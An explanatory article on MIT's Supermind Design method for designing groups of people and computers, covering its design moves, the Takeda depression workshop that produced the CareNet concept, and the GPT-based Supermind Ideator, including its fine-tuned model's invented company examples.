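# Supermind Design and the Supermind Ideator: MIT's method and AI tool for designing groups of people and computers

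## What a supermind is and how the design moves work

Supermind Design is a method for generating ideas about how groups of people and computers could work together on a problem. It comes from the Center for Collective Intelligence (CCI) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The user writes down a problem and applies a "move" to it. A move is a set question that turns one statement of a problem or solution into another, so "selling groceries" may become "selling" or "advertising groceries". CCI also runs a web tool, the Supermind Ideator, which applies the moves through a large language model, an AI system that produces text in response to written instructions called prompts.

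The method takes its name from Malone's 2018 book *Superminds*, which defines a supermind as "a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent". The *Supermind Design Primer* (2021), the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's short guide to the method, lists companies, governments, labour markets, scientific communities, the editors of Wikipedia and the US economy as examples. The individuals need not be people. In an interview with Guszcza and Schwartz (2019), also titled *Superminds*, Malone said that a supermind could consist of computers alone, or of bees, ants or even bacteria. In the book, he also counts the human brain as a supermind because it is a group of neurons.

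The definition is so wide that it is hard to think of a functioning group that doesn't qualify, and the word "seem" leaves the judgment to the observer. It is therefore more useful for a designer to ask what kind of supermind a group is, and what other kind could replace it, than to ask whether it is one at all. Most of the method's specific content consists of lists for answering those first two questions.

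Thomas Malone, a professor of management at MIT, is the founding director of the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence (CCI). In late 2018 the centre launched the Collective Intelligence Design Lab (CIDL) to work with sponsoring organisations on their own problems. According to the centre's *Collective Intelligence Design Lab (CIDL)* page, the lab aims to design systems that can keep solving problems of the same sort, as well as solving the sponsor's immediate problem. Gianni Giacomelli became the lab's head of innovation design. He joined when the lab began, after a career in corporate innovation, according to the centre's *Gianni Giacomelli* biography.

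### Stages and phases

CCI divides design into three stages: defining the problem, generating ideas and evaluating them. The moves apply only to the first two. For evaluation, the primer gives ordinary advice, such as asking other people, building a simple prototype, or rating the ideas on time, cost and quality.

Within the stages, CCI recommends alternating between a divergent phase, in which a group produces many possibilities, and a convergent phase, in which it narrows them to a few. *Supermind Ideator* (Rick, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2023) relates this to the Double Diamond, an established model of design in which people first widen and narrow their view of the problem and then do the same with solutions. The group produces many ideas because that gives it a better chance of finding a few good ones. CCI tells users to take any idea that comes to them unprompted and to try a move when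 they get stuck, but they don't have to use all of the moves.

### The basic design moves

The primer has six moves in two groups. Zoom Out, Zoom In and Analogize are the basic design moves, which CCI considers useful for designing anything.

To Zoom Out, the designer asks what the bigger picture is, or what more general idea includes the current one. In CCI's example, stocking shelves becomes selling groceries, then selling, then making money. These steps involve two different relations, since stocking shelves is a part of selling groceries and selling groceries is a type of selling. CCI recommends the move because people who look one level up often find that the real problem is not the one they started with.

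Zoom In goes the other way, from an idea to its parts or types. For example, selling food leads to selling food from a truck, then to selling ice cream from a truck, then to advertising the ice cream. The move is useful when a problem is too general to act on, and it can help people find where a change would have the most effect.

With Analogize, the designer asks what the problem resembles. CCI's instructions show that this move combines the other two. The designer zooms out from the original idea to a more general one, then zooms in on a different type of the general idea. For example, a designer might zoom out from car design to product design, zoom in on daily newspapers, and then consider developing cars with the rapid methods newspapers use. CCI prefers distant analogies to close ones because it considers another industry more likely to yield something new than best practice in one's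 own. The primer offers no evidence for this, though it is a plausible rule of thumb.

An analogy helps more when it comes with details a designer can reuse. In *Using Supermind Design and Generative AI to reinvent the Future of Work*, Laubacher, Heyman and colleagues (2024) wanted better ways to match workers with employers. The Ideator suggested comparisons with students and universities, doctors and patients, and businesses and investors, as well as the system that assigns medical students to hospital training posts. The medical match is arguably the most useful of these comparisons, because it runs on an algorithm whose rules a designer can study and borrow. A member of the team then noted that Google uses a similar algorithm to assign staff to projects.

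### The supermind design moves

Groupify, Cognify and Technify concern kinds of group, mental processes and technologies. Each comes with a checklist, which the basic moves lack.

With Groupify, a designer asks what kinds of group could achieve the goal. The answer may be to give a group something that one person does now, or to change how an existing group makes decisions. Malone distinguishes five kinds of group by how they decide. The examples below come from *Shaping a collaborative future*, his interview in Asian Management Insights.

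| Kind of group | How it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Members delegate decisions to particular individuals | Google, where algorithms make the operational decisions behind each search result and people manage the algorithms |
| Democracy | Members vote | "Liquid" democracy, in which voters may pass their vote on an issue to another person or to a computer |
| Market | The outcome is the sum of agreements between individual buyers and sellers | Financial markets where programs trade alongside people |
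| Community | Members reach an informal consensus based on shared norms and reputations | Wikipedia, where people and bots edit the same articles |
| Ecosystem | Whoever has most power prevails, and the fittest survive | Countries competing in trade, culture and war |

The primer's example is a company whose personnel department decides who will staff each project. Replacing that hierarchy with a market creates an internal exchange that matches employees to projects. Malone acknowledges that real organisations usually combine several of the five kinds of supermind. The ecosystem is a little awkward as a design option because it describes what happens without cooperation, while the other four kinds all involve some.

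With Cognify the designer asks which cognitive processes the goal requires. There are five:

- Sense: take in information about the world.
- Remember: recall information from the past.
- Create: produce options for action.
- Decide: choose among the options.
- Learn: get better at all of these with experience.

CCI's diagram also shows "Act", which the five processes lead to. Cognify is meant to help people look at one piece of intelligent behaviour at a time. For instance, selling a consulting engagement includes deciding what fee structure to propose, and people may have ideas about that smaller task that they didn't have when thinking about the whole sale. Cognify alone seldom yields a solution, so CCI advises following it with other moves to work out how a group might carry out the process.

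Technify means asking how technologies could help. For example, an algorithm could replace a manager in assigning people to tasks, or a group could make a decision by online voting. Any technology counts, but CCI is especially interested in computers and gives them four possible roles, which differ mainly in how much the computer does without instruction. People control a tool, such as a spreadsheet, at all times. An assistant, such as a spelling corrector, works without constant attention and may take some initiative. A peer does the same kind of work as the people around it. Malone described to Guszcza and Schwartz an experiment in which he and Yiftach Nagar let algorithms bet alongside people on the next play in American football games. Malone (2019) reports in a set of slides, *Human-Computer Collaboration*, that the combined predictions were more accurate than those of people or computers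 alone. A manager delegates tasks, gives directions or evaluates work. Malone's example is the traffic light, which replaced police officers at busy junctions without objection.

### From a doctor to a social network

The primer shows the moves at work in a chain that starts from the question "How can a doctor diagnose depression?"

1. Groupify: a doctor's office takes the place of the single doctor.
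2. Zoom Out: the question widens to the healthcare system of which the office is a part.
3. Zoom Out again: the healthcare system gives way to society as a whole.
4. Zoom In: the question comes back down to the communities within a society.
5. Technify: the communities become online social networks.
6. Cognify: "diagnose" shrinks to "sense", the same substitution that CCI uses elsewhere in the primer to illustrate this move.
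7. Technify again: machine learning, software that finds patterns in data, could pick out signs of depression in the way people communicate on those networks.

The labels in this chain are loose. A community is one of Malone's five kinds of group, so a designer could also have reached the fourth step by Groupify, but CCI tells users not to worry about classifying their thoughts. More importantly, the question changes along the way. The chain begins with a doctor making a diagnosis and ends with software noticing signs, which is closer to screening. Somebody would still have to decide what to do about a positive result, and none of the seven steps addresses whether people would accept such monitoring.

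The moves also give no guidance on which path to follow. With six moves to choose from at each of seven steps, a designer could build 279,936 different sequences, even if every move produced only one new question. CCI presents its chain as a simplified example and recommends generating dozens or hundreds of possibilities. A designer can therefore see a single path to a good idea only afterwards. Much of the work is choosing among the possibilities, and the method has no moves for that.

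### How the list of moves changed

The chain refers to a real project, CIDL's 2019 work with the drug company Takeda on depression in Japan. But it cannot be a transcript of that work, because three of its seven steps are zooms, and neither kind of zoom was on the list that Takeda's executives received.

The moves date from the weeks between the project's two workshops, in April and May 2019, as Laubacher, Giacomelli and colleagues (2020), in *Using a supermind to design a supermind*, recount. At a team meeting David Sun Kong, who directed a community biology project at the MIT Media Lab, suggested taking a decision that one person or a defined group makes at present and "superminding" it: considering how each of the five kinds of group might make it instead. Malone saw that this was one instance of something more general, a systematic way to explore alternatives to current practice. He coined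 the term "conceptual moves" and prepared seven of them for the second workshop:

- Verbify: restate the item as an activity, with a verb.
- Cognify: identify the cognitive processes involved.
- Supermind: Kong's suggestion.
- Generalize: go, for example, from tracking travel expenses to tracking all expenses.
- Specialize: go from travel expenses to international travel expenses.
- Distant Analogies: borrow from another field, a technique that Malone had used in an earlier project, the Process Handbook.
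- Technify: find a technology that could transform the activity.

CIDL later added four more moves. Zoom In and Zoom Out dealt with parts and wholes, Assign with who would do an activity, and Incentivize with what would motivate them, whether money, glory or love. The lab also renamed Supermind to Groupify, to make the shift to a group perspective clearer, and Distant Analogies to Analogize, so that every move's name was a verb. The changes came in stages, as Malone's 2019 slides show eleven moves and use the new name Analogize but the old name Supermind.

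By June 2021 the eleven moves had become six. Zoom Out now covers generalisations as well as wholes, and Zoom In covers types as well as parts, which seems to have made Generalize and Specialize redundant. Verbify, Assign and Incentivize also disappeared. The loss of Assign is a pity, because none of the six remaining moves includes a prompt to think about who should be in the group, and Malone's own research suggests that this matters. He told Guszcza and Schwartz that he and his colleagues had tested groups on a range of tasks and found that members' individual intelligence was only moderately correlated with how well the group did. Social perceptiveness and evenly shared conversation mattered as well.

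This history explains most of the conflicting counts of the moves. Rick and colleagues list the "parts" and "types" versions of each zoom separately, which makes eight moves before they add some experimental ones for the Ideator. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Supermind Design* web page gives the number as seven but doesn't list them. That figure may be left over from Malone's original seven or from an earlier edition, since the Center's page for the *Supermind Design Primer* records two releases numbered 1.0 before version 2.0, but this is a guess. In practice, the six moves in version 2.0 are the ones to learn.

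### Comparison with design thinking

Design thinking is a set of techniques that practitioners first developed to design things such as industrial products, websites and apps. Supermind Design shares much with it, including alternating between divergent and convergent phases and spending time on the problem before settling on a solution. CCI says the two are compatible and encourages people to mix them.

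Design thinking and CCI's moves differ in where the ideas come from. Design thinkers observe people in everyday settings, or map the steps a patient goes through from first symptom to treatment. All six of CCI's moves operate on a sentence, so a designer can apply them quickly without leaving the desk, but they add no facts about the people the design is for. At Takeda, the organisers borrowed observation and journey mapping from design thinking to gather those facts.

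Laubacher and colleagues go further, claiming that design thinking lacks formal methods for conceptualising large systems of people and computers, and that the moves address this limitation. They cite no survey of design methods to support the claim, and it is too broad in several respects.

Half of the moves are not distinctive to Supermind Design. CCI describes the basic design moves as similar to many other design methods, and Malone told Asian Management Insights that they are part of many other creativity techniques. Rick and colleagues trace them to sources that include Stanford's design school and Alex Osborn, whose book *Applied Imagination* is a classic on creative technique. Anything new must be in the other moves, Groupify, Cognify and Technify. Even these work much like Zoom In, since picking out the "sense" part of a diagnosis is a way of looking at one of its parts. Their real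 addition is a list of options for each move. A team told only to think of alternatives may well never consider a market or a vote, but a team given the list of five kinds of group has to consider both, if only to reject them.

"Formal" is also too strong a word for the moves, which are systematic in the way a checklist is. Two people who apply the same move to the same problem can get quite different results, and there is no rule for deciding which of them applied it correctly.

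The field was also less empty than the claim implies. Laubacher and colleagues note in the same paper that designers increasingly apply design thinking to human systems, including complex social problems. *101 Design Methods* (Kumar, 2012), a textbook published seven years before the moves, includes "Think of Innovations as Systems" among its four core principles, although such a principle gives no guidance on dividing decisions between people and machines. The closest equivalent is probably a playbook from Nesta, a British innovation foundation, which is also a structured guide to designing collective intelligence. Its users start by choosing the purpose the collective intelligence will serve, and case studies show how purposes combine. CCI's moves, by contrast, start from any problem and leave open whether the answer will involve a crowd, an algorithm or a different way of voting.

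## Running a Supermind Design workshop

The best-documented use of Supermind Design is the project CIDL ran with Takeda, the Japanese drug company, between March 2019 and February 2020. Laubacher and colleagues describe it in enough detail for another organiser to copy the procedure, and they are frank about what went badly. However, they all took part in the project, so their account is not independent.

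### Framing the challenge

CIDL partnered with Takeda's Center for Scientific Leadership and Innovation, which the company's research division had formed early in 2019 to help staff work in new ways. The two teams spent March planning. They used four questions from an earlier CCI framework, the Collective Intelligence Genome: what a group does, who does it, why they do it and how.

Their first answer to "what" was to find radically new ways to organise healthcare using technology, which was far too broad for two workshops. After consulting executives in Japan, they narrowed it to depression among working-age Japanese adults. Takeda had commercial as well as medical reasons for this choice. It was strong in neuroscience, had reached its millionth patient for depression, and had a new antidepressant that might do well in Japan. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Takeda Superminds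 Program* page gives a figure of about 3.4 million potential patients a year there.

The final question asked for "innovative socio-technical solutions (superminds)", which decided the form of the answer in advance. A group that concluded that Japan needed shorter working hours or more psychiatrists would have been off topic. The primer from the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence warns against fixing on a solution before defining the problem, so an organiser who follows this advice would leave the quoted phrase out of the question, though a sponsor who wants a new system may insist on it.

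It also helps to let the question change. In the first workshop the fellows, as Takeda called the participants, talked a lot about the stigma of depression in Japan, and by the end they saw it as a central obstacle to diagnosis and treatment. The eventual design therefore offers users help becoming happier, whether or not they think of themselves as depressed.

### Choosing participants

Takeda chose 38 executives from Japan, North America and Europe, most of whom worked in digital health, drug development or corporate strategy. The organisers looked beyond the people senior management had marked for promotion. Magdalena Schoeneich, who led Takeda's innovation centre, used her contacts across the company to find enthusiastic people with an unusual point of view, including several whom Takeda would normally have considered too junior. According to Laubacher and colleagues, these "unusual suspects"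 brought particular energy to the work. Because the fellows had to fit the project around their regular jobs, the organisers appealed to their desire to gain recognition within the company and help patients.

All 38 participants worked for Takeda, and the paper mentions no patients or family carers among them. The fellows learned about patients from colleagues. Two employees gave a webinar on a typical Japanese patient's path through depression, and a Takeda clinic staff member spoke in Tokyo. A Shinto priest who had once been a diplomat also spoke there. This was too little information about patients for a method whose moves add no facts, and inviting a few patients would have been an easy improvement.

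An organiser also has to decide how many people to involve at each point. In *Augmented Collective Intelligence*, a guidebook for practitioners, Giacomelli (2020) suggests matching the size of the group to the task. A crowd of 50 or more can supply perspectives and criticise ideas, a group of ten or more experts can recall what has worked before, and fewer than five individual experts can frame the problem and draft concepts. Live meetings work well for small groups, while surveys and message threads suit large ones.

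### Teaching the method

The fellows first met at MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 1 and 2 April 2019. The organisers treated the two days mainly as practice. Malone introduced the five kinds of group and the five cognitive processes. The fellows then looked at a grid with the stages of dealing with depression, from prediction to keeping up treatment, on one side and doctors, hospitals, drug companies and payers on the other. They said which areas interested them, and Takeda's team sorted them into eight groups.

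Each group broke the problem into parts, mapped the experiences of the people involved, and then considered other kinds of group, new technologies and distant analogies. Two of the analogies dealt with stigma. One was Cup of Noodles, which gradually changed widespread habits in Japan. The other was the Scandinavian sauna, where men talk about things they would not discuss elsewhere. The sauna analogy led the fellows to ask whether Japan had a similar place.

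Malone presented the first seven moves only on the afternoon of 20 May, at the second workshop, and the groups had to finish their concepts the next day. Although the Cambridge exercises had already overlapped with some of the moves, this timing makes Takeda a weaker test of the moves as a set than its prominence in CCI's materials suggests. Now that the moves exist, an organiser could teach them at the start and let people practise on a small problem before they tackle the real one.

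### Generating ideas in parallel

Between the workshops, the fellows met by videoconference to map the experience of patients, doctors and others in more detail and mark where things go wrong. A scribe collected their ideas on Padlet, an online pinboard. Meanwhile, the organisers prepared lists of analogies and technologies and cut the number of groups from eight to six. Each new group took the perspective of either physicians or caregivers at one of three stages.

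The second workshop took place at a Takeda site in Tokyo on 20 and 21 May. Every group had a facilitator, and the exercises gave members roles such as data explorer, illustrator and contrarian. Many members had not worked together before, so one facilitator asked people which of Malone's five kinds of group their family had been when they were growing up. This is a clever ice-breaker because it also teaches the five kinds. At the end of the first day, the fellows went out to watch how people socialise in a shopping mall, a park, a bar or a Shinto shrine. On the second day, they turned their ideas into storyboards of three to seven frames and presented them to one another.

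| Stage | Physicians' perspective | Caregivers' perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Smile@Work and Smile@Life, an app that helps physicians detect stress among employees | Apps, wearable devices and trackers from the employer, whom the group treated as the caregiver |
| Diagnosis | A tool that records a daily happiness rating and looks for patterns linked to depression | A public health campaign across all media |
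| Treatment | DEMI, a system that gathers data on wellbeing from patients, families, health workers and the community | CareNet, which gives caregivers online access to digital counsellors, communities and volunteers |

The grid ensured that somebody thought about each stage from both sides, but the ideas still overlapped. Four of the six concepts depend on collecting data about how a person is doing, and all but one involve a new digital service. The exception is the public health campaign, which would need money from the government or a public-private partnership.

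### Voting and rating

At some point the group has to stop adding ideas and choose among them, and voting is the quickest way. In one version that Giacomelli describes, participants use coloured stickers to mark each idea as great, as promising but in need of development, or as hard to do or less valuable.

A popular idea still needs scrutiny after the vote. Suppose a group starts with the problem of detecting Covid-19, narrows it to getting people to report their contacts honestly, and then proposes rewarding people who do. That idea might well win a vote, but it would also give people a reason to invent contacts.

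People may vote for an idea because it is easy to grasp, so it makes sense to use a vote to shorten the list and then rate the remaining ideas on criteria such as cost and difficulty. Giacomelli describes several exercises for this step. In one, participants plot the parts of a solution by importance and difficulty. In another, a "pre-mortem", they imagine that it is three years later and the project has failed, and they explain why.

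At Takeda, the groups followed set steps for clustering and evaluating their own ideas, but Laubacher and colleagues report no systematic rating of the six finished concepts. Readers cannot tell from their account which concept was strongest, or whether the final combination was better than any of its parts. CIDL started work on tools for evaluating and selecting ideas only after the project.

### Combining the concepts into CareNet

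The organisers merged the six concepts instead of picking a winner, but first sought outside comments. CIDL and a community biology group at the MIT Media Lab recruited 14 people connected with MIT, who commented on the concepts online during July. On 31 July the same group held a 90-minute online session to produce further ideas about the system's aims, how to meet them and what would persuade people to take part, and then sorted the ideas into clusters.

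In August and September, Giacomelli went through all this material, picked out the main themes and wrote a single concept with input from the rest of CIDL. He kept the name CareNet from the sixth group, but the concept was now much larger. It would detect signs of depression and suggest what to do, depending on how serious they were. Mental health experts would make the diagnoses and recommendations with the help of AI.

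Most parts of CareNet are easy to trace to the groups' earlier ideas. Smile@, from the first group, became the side for people who simply want to feel better, some of whom might be at risk of depression. DEMI, from the fifth, became the side for people who already have a diagnosis. Both would come in a public version and one that employers could offer their staff, much as the second group had proposed. To find early signs, CareNet would draw on social media posts, phone sensors, reports from people close to the user and the weather. Its designers recognised that users would need ironclad assurances of privacy, a requirement that would be hard to meet.

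Laubacher and colleagues say that this kind of synthesis is common in corporate innovation, and participants reviewed the result. But this is the hardest step to reproduce, because it depended so much on one experienced person's judgment. An organiser with enough time could ask two people to write separate syntheses. If they proposed very different systems, the sponsor would learn how much the outcome depended on the writer.

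### What became of CareNet

There is no public sign that anyone has built CareNet. MIT News' *How to tackle depression in Japan?* (2020) called it a theoretical platform, and CCI's page on the programme calls it a theoretical technology. The abstract of the paper by Laubacher and colleagues says that Takeda "is developing" the concept with others in the Japanese healthcare system, but the body says only that Takeda is exploring whether to offer the design freely, in the hope that an existing organisation or a social entrepreneur will take it on. Takeda would contribute advice, help with finding partners and possibly some initial money. By August 2022, Giacomelli's guidebook was still describing a concept, available under a licence that lets anyone build on it.

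CareNet never reached the point where patients could use it, so it provides no evidence about whether the method leads to systems that work.

Takeda also wanted to teach its people new ways of working, and the organisers have more evidence on this aim. After the Tokyo workshop, all survey respondents said they were somewhat or very likely to share the methods with their teams, and 93% said the same about recommending the programme to colleagues. 86% expected the method to have some or a great effect on their work. These are good results for a corporate workshop, but the paper doesn't give the number of fellows who answered, and all three questions were about what people expected to happen.

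Takeda also tracked how the ideas spread from the fellows to their contacts, and from those contacts to others. By the end of 2019, it had counted more than 200 people the ideas had reached, in a company of nearly 50,000. One group that designs medical devices expressed interest in using the approach to involve patients more in a new product. This shows that the fellows talked about what they had learned, which is more than many training courses achieve, but it doesn't show that anyone made better decisions.

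Laubacher and colleagues admit that they could not separate the method's contribution from that of the fellows, the MIT group and the synthesis. They report Giacomelli's opinion that many key elements of CareNet, such as its combination of sensors and algorithms with experts, friends and colleagues, came from the emphasis on superminds, but Giacomelli wrote the synthesis and co-wrote the paper. The challenge had also asked for a supermind from the beginning, so it is unsurprising that CareNet resembled one. To find out what the method added, CIDL would have needed other groups to work on the same question without it.

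### What went wrong

The fellows' attendance was uneven. Some stayed involved throughout, while others gave the project their attention only when they were in the room. Laubacher and colleagues suggest pairing senior people, who would contribute expertise in short bursts, with junior colleagues who can spare more hours.

The organisers were overstretched too, especially just before the workshops. They had set a timetable suited to a consulting firm but lacked the staff for it, and CIDL was still inventing many of its methods during the project. Takeda employees who knew design thinking had to help write the exercises. The paper recommends written instructions that participants can keep, with a short statement of what each exercise should produce, and templates for collecting the results.

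CIDL put together the project's software in a hurry, using Google Docs and the messaging service Slack, and Takeda's IT department at times thought these were not secure enough. An organiser can avoid this problem by getting the tools approved beforehand or by working as a guest on the company's own systems.

It was also unclear who was in charge. CIDL was responsible for the research and Takeda's innovation centre for its employees' time, so the two teams made decisions by rough consensus after long and sometimes difficult discussions. In Malone's terms, they ran the project as a community. The paper proposes no remedy, but a little more hierarchy, with one named person to settle disagreements, would probably have helped.

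Besides Takeda, the Supermind Design page of the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence lists a programme with Deloitte, a professional services firm, and a use of the method on Covid-19. The center now lists Deloitte as a former sponsor.

### Materials for organisers

The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence (CCI) publishes a primer, a set of facilitation tools and a library of examples. The primer is short enough to read before a workshop, and version 2.0 is the newest that CCI lists. The library is meant to supply analogies and cases when a group runs out of its own. *A CAD tool for supermind design*, a 2020 MIT thesis, describes a similar library, which sorts organisational designs, business activities and processes into systematic categories for users of a software tool. Organisations that want help, including governments and non-profits, can approach CIDL through CCI.

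Giacomelli's site, supermind.design, is separate, although he thanks Malone and other members of CCI. Its main publication is his guidebook of about 300 pages, first published in March 2020 and at version 11.6 by August 2022. He uses "augmented collective intelligence" to mean what large networks of people and machines can achieve together when somebody designs and manages the connections between them.

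The guidebook is most useful for the period after a workshop, when somebody has to make the new group function. Giacomelli divides that work into four parts:

- Who: find the people and machines that could contribute, and make them visible to one another.
- Why: give them incentives that fit the goal.
- What: supply them with relevant information from outside.
- How: provide the technology and working practices for collaboration.

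These are again the four questions of the Collective Intelligence Genome, except that "what" now refers to information instead of the task. Giacomelli's main example is a retraining programme at Genpact, the professional services company where he was head of innovation. Subject experts helped choose and explain the material, and a central team watched activity across the network to see where help was needed.

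The guidebook has a table of about thirty workshop exercises, marked by whether they help a group sense, remember, create or decide. Most come from design thinking, and several are close to CCI's moves under different names. "Abstraction laddering" resembles the two zooms, "alternate worlds" is Analogize, and the "which supermind" assessment addresses the same question as Groupify. A facilitator who knows the six moves can therefore skip much of the table and concentrate on the exercises for testing and choosing ideas, which the primer covers least.

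The guidebook's advice on technology is more dated than its exercises. The 2022 edition presents GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, as astonishing, and software that searches for analogies on a group's behalf as a future development. Later publications on supermind.design include *Positive Futures 2030* (2022), which applies augmented collective intelligence to visions of the future.

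## Using the Supermind Ideator

CCI spent several years trying to turn its method into software before it built the Ideator. The early attempts were theses by MIT students whom Malone supervised. In *Ideation tool for creating collectively intelligent systems*, Russell (2019) built a program for mapping a complicated system, with prompts to help the user see it differently, and compiled a database of case studies. A year later, in *A CAD tool for supermind design*, El Bachir Boumhaout took as a model the computer-aided design software that engineers use to draw and alter a part before anyone makes it. Boumhaout wanted managers and consultants to be able to configure an organisation similarly, using a library of existing designs.

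Liew (2021), in *Computer-aided design tools for superminds*, investigated who would want such a tool and what they would need from it, then designed the features and interface for one that would run on GPT-3. Russell's and Boumhaout's tools could prompt the user or supply a stored case, but a language model could write new ideas about the user's own problem, as the Ideator does. The best-documented version of the Ideator is the one Rick and colleagues described in November 2023.

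### From a problem to a list of ideas

The user types a problem into a box on the left of the screen, completing a sentence that begins "I want to". Three options follow, and the ideas appear on the right.

| Option | Moves it runs |
|---|---|
| Explore Problem | Zoom In and Zoom Out (each for parts and for types), Analogize, Reflect, Reformulate, Case examples |
| Explore Solutions | Groupify (five kinds of group), Cognify (five cognitive processes), Technify |
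| More Choices | Any of these moves, which the user picks individually |

CCI added three experimental moves that are not in the primer, Reflect, Reformulate and Case examples, because they seemed to suit what GPT could do. Reflect looks for things missing from the problem statement, Reformulate rewrites the statement, and Case examples relates the problem to real companies and products. Rick and colleagues believe that nobody had used the three in systematic idea-generation exercises before. That is hard to accept for Reformulate, since restating the problem is a standard part of design thinking, although having software do the restating is new.

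Explore Problem and Explore Solutions correspond to the two halves of the Double Diamond. CCI wanted the interface to do some of the work of a human facilitator, who makes a group spend time on the problem before it proposes anything. Rick and colleagues contrast this with a chatbot, which tries to satisfy the user at every turn, and note that most people are not expert at writing prompts. CCI uses the word "scaffolding" for its combination of ready-made prompts and an interface that leads the user through a method. The scaffolding is fairly light, since all three options appear together and an impatient user can go straight to solutions.

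Each move produces at least one idea, so if Explore Solutions covers every kind of group and every cognitive process, a single click yields at least eleven. To keep track of them, the user can rate each idea thumbs-up or thumbs-down and bookmark it to save it to a personal collection. It makes sense to bookmark generously at this point, even when only a phrase in an idea is good, because the user can combine the fragments later.

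### How a move becomes a prompt

The software has three layers. The top layer is the interface, which runs in the user's web browser. The middle layer is an application programming interface (API), code through which programs exchange requests. CCI stores the moves in this layer. The bottom layer is the language model, which in 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, including some versions that CCI had trained further.

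For a simple move such as Reflect, the middle layer does little more than insert the user's problem into a fixed text. The problem is followed by the questions "What am I missing? What else should I think about when formulating my need?" and then by an instruction to use the answers to write better problem statements. The program sends all this to GPT and displays the response. Users never see the instructions, but they could type the same ones into a chatbot.

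The Reflect move uses a "zero-shot" prompt, which contains instructions but no examples. Other moves use "few-shot" prompts, which also contain a few sample problems with suitable answers for the model to imitate. A developer can add further settings, such as text that marks where the model should stop or the name of a specially trained model.

Because a move can be so short, Rick and colleagues hoped that consultants and researchers would write their own. They suggested moves for lateral thinking, a family of techniques for escaping habitual lines of thought, and for Porter's five forces, a framework for analysing competition in an industry. In 2023 they acknowledged that they had not yet shown a community extending the tool.

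### The creativity setting

More Choices also lets the user set the "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Before the draw, the software adjusts the probabilities for temperature T by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

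Suppose that at a temperature of 1.0 three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At 0.7 the chance of the least likely word falls to about 5%, and at 1.3 it rises to about 14%. Over a whole paragraph, these differences make the text noticeably more conventional at 0.7 and less conventional at 1.3.

The Ideator offers three temperatures, Low (0.7), Medium (1.0) and High (1.3), and calls the setting "Creativity" to avoid confusing people. The name overstates the effect, because a high temperature makes the wording less predictable, which may produce an unusual idea or just unusual phrasing. Results vary a good deal even at Low, so a user who wants more ideas can also run the same move again at the same setting.

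### The invented companies

CCI also wanted the Ideator to produce ideas with more organisational detail than the general model gave. It collected about 1,600 examples of real organisations solving problems in innovative ways, and labelled each with the problem and the Groupify or Cognify move it illustrated. It then used them for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialised examples. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model itself and therefore its predictions.

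The fine-tuned model learned to respond to a problem with text that reads like a case study. For example, Rick and colleagues asked it for better ways to retrain employees whose jobs had been automated. For Groupify, with a market as the kind of group, the model described a Swiss logistics company called Travida whose platform, Morpheus, collected training needs from a crowd and matched people with training places. For Cognify, with "remember" as the process, it described Microsoft experimenting with retraining in a mixture of real and virtual environments.

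Neither case is real. The model combined fragments of CCI's cases with material from its general training, and it produced the company names the same way as the rest of the text. The Microsoft example has little to do with remembering. It is also arguably the more misleading one, because a reader who has never heard of Travida may look it up but see no reason to check an ordinary-sounding experiment at Microsoft.

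Rick and colleagues consider the inventions more likely to be an advantage than a fault. They want the tool to stimulate the user rather than retrieve facts, and they cite research in which exposure to other people's ideas helped participants come up with their own. The Travida case partly supports this view. An internal market for training places is a reasonable suggestion whether or not a Swiss firm has tried one, and describing a working platform makes the idea easier to picture than the word "market" alone does.

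But if a company really had run such a platform, that would also suggest that somebody could build it and that some employees were willing to use it. An invented example provides no such evidence. The Ideator discloses the risk by labeling these outputs "possible (maybe fictitious)" ideas, but the same label covers everything the fine-tuned model produces, so it doesn't help the user tell true cases from false ones. The label can also get lost when somebody copies the text into a presentation, and a colleague who then reads that Microsoft already does this has no reason to doubt it.

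The safest practice is to delete the company's name before saving the idea and to write it as a proposal, such as "we could match people with training places through an internal market". Anyone who wants to cite a precedent should find it in an independent source. The same applies to Case examples. Although it is meant to give real companies, Rick and colleagues describe no database or search behind it.

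CCI could have avoided much of the problem by also showing users the real cases. Russell and Boumhaout both planned a collection that people could consult. CCI instead used the 1,600 cases to train the Ideator, and a user who likes an invented example cannot see which real cases it resembles.

### The Accenture project

The fullest published example of the Ideator in use comes from a joint project between CCI and the consulting firm Accenture on matching employers with workers. One part of the project dealt with matching algorithms, and the other with the organisational questions of how to collect the information an algorithm needs, persuade people to provide it and use it well. Laubacher and colleagues describe the second part in their 2024 white paper.

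The team started with a long question: how could new combinations of people and algorithms assess skills, identify opportunities for retraining and match employers with candidates, including "hidden" workers who had left the labour force during the pandemic? The team discussed it and reviewed the business press before using the Ideator. The discussions had already raised many points, including the role of recruiters and staffing agencies, the importance of qualities like resilience that a CV doesn't show, and the possibility of hiring people without degrees for jobs that used to require one.

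The team then entered six problem statements from the project proposal and the discussions. The useful results came mainly from two moves. One was Analogize, which produced the medical match and similar comparisons. When the team entered a statement about helping the workers whom the pandemic had hurt most, Analogize instead suggested comparisons with helping low-income families in the housing market, children from difficult backgrounds in education, patients who lack access to healthcare and people who face disparities in criminal justice. Other users can benefit from entering several versions of a problem, since a change of emphasis can lead to analogies from different fields.

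The other useful move appeared on the screen as "What Am I Missing?", which seems to be Reflect under a friendlier name. It raised several points that the team regarded as important but had not yet given much attention:

- Employers could offer flexible schedules, job-sharing or better pay alongside improved matching.
- Workers who retrain have limited time and money, and need support.
- Bias could enter through the algorithms.
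- Any solution could run into resource constraints or have unintended consequences.

The second point is the best because it identifies a specific reason a retraining scheme might fail. The last point would apply to almost any project. It could still be useful, since people forget obvious things, but a checklist could have supplied it. The team reported only the outputs it found most interesting and gave no total, so readers cannot tell how many it discarded.

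The team next prepared a shorter question for two workshops with leaders of Accenture's Talent and Organization practice, which advises clients on their workforces. It asked how algorithms and the organisational processes around them could match employers' needs with available candidates more effectively. The team had changed the first version mostly by cutting, removing skills assessment, retraining and hidden workers. The Ideator's point about supporting retrainees had addressed part of the material they cut. Laubacher and colleagues say the new wording drew on the discussions, the reading and the Ideator, but nothing in it is clearly the Ideator's work. The tool may have contributed more to the list of themes the team also took to the workshops.

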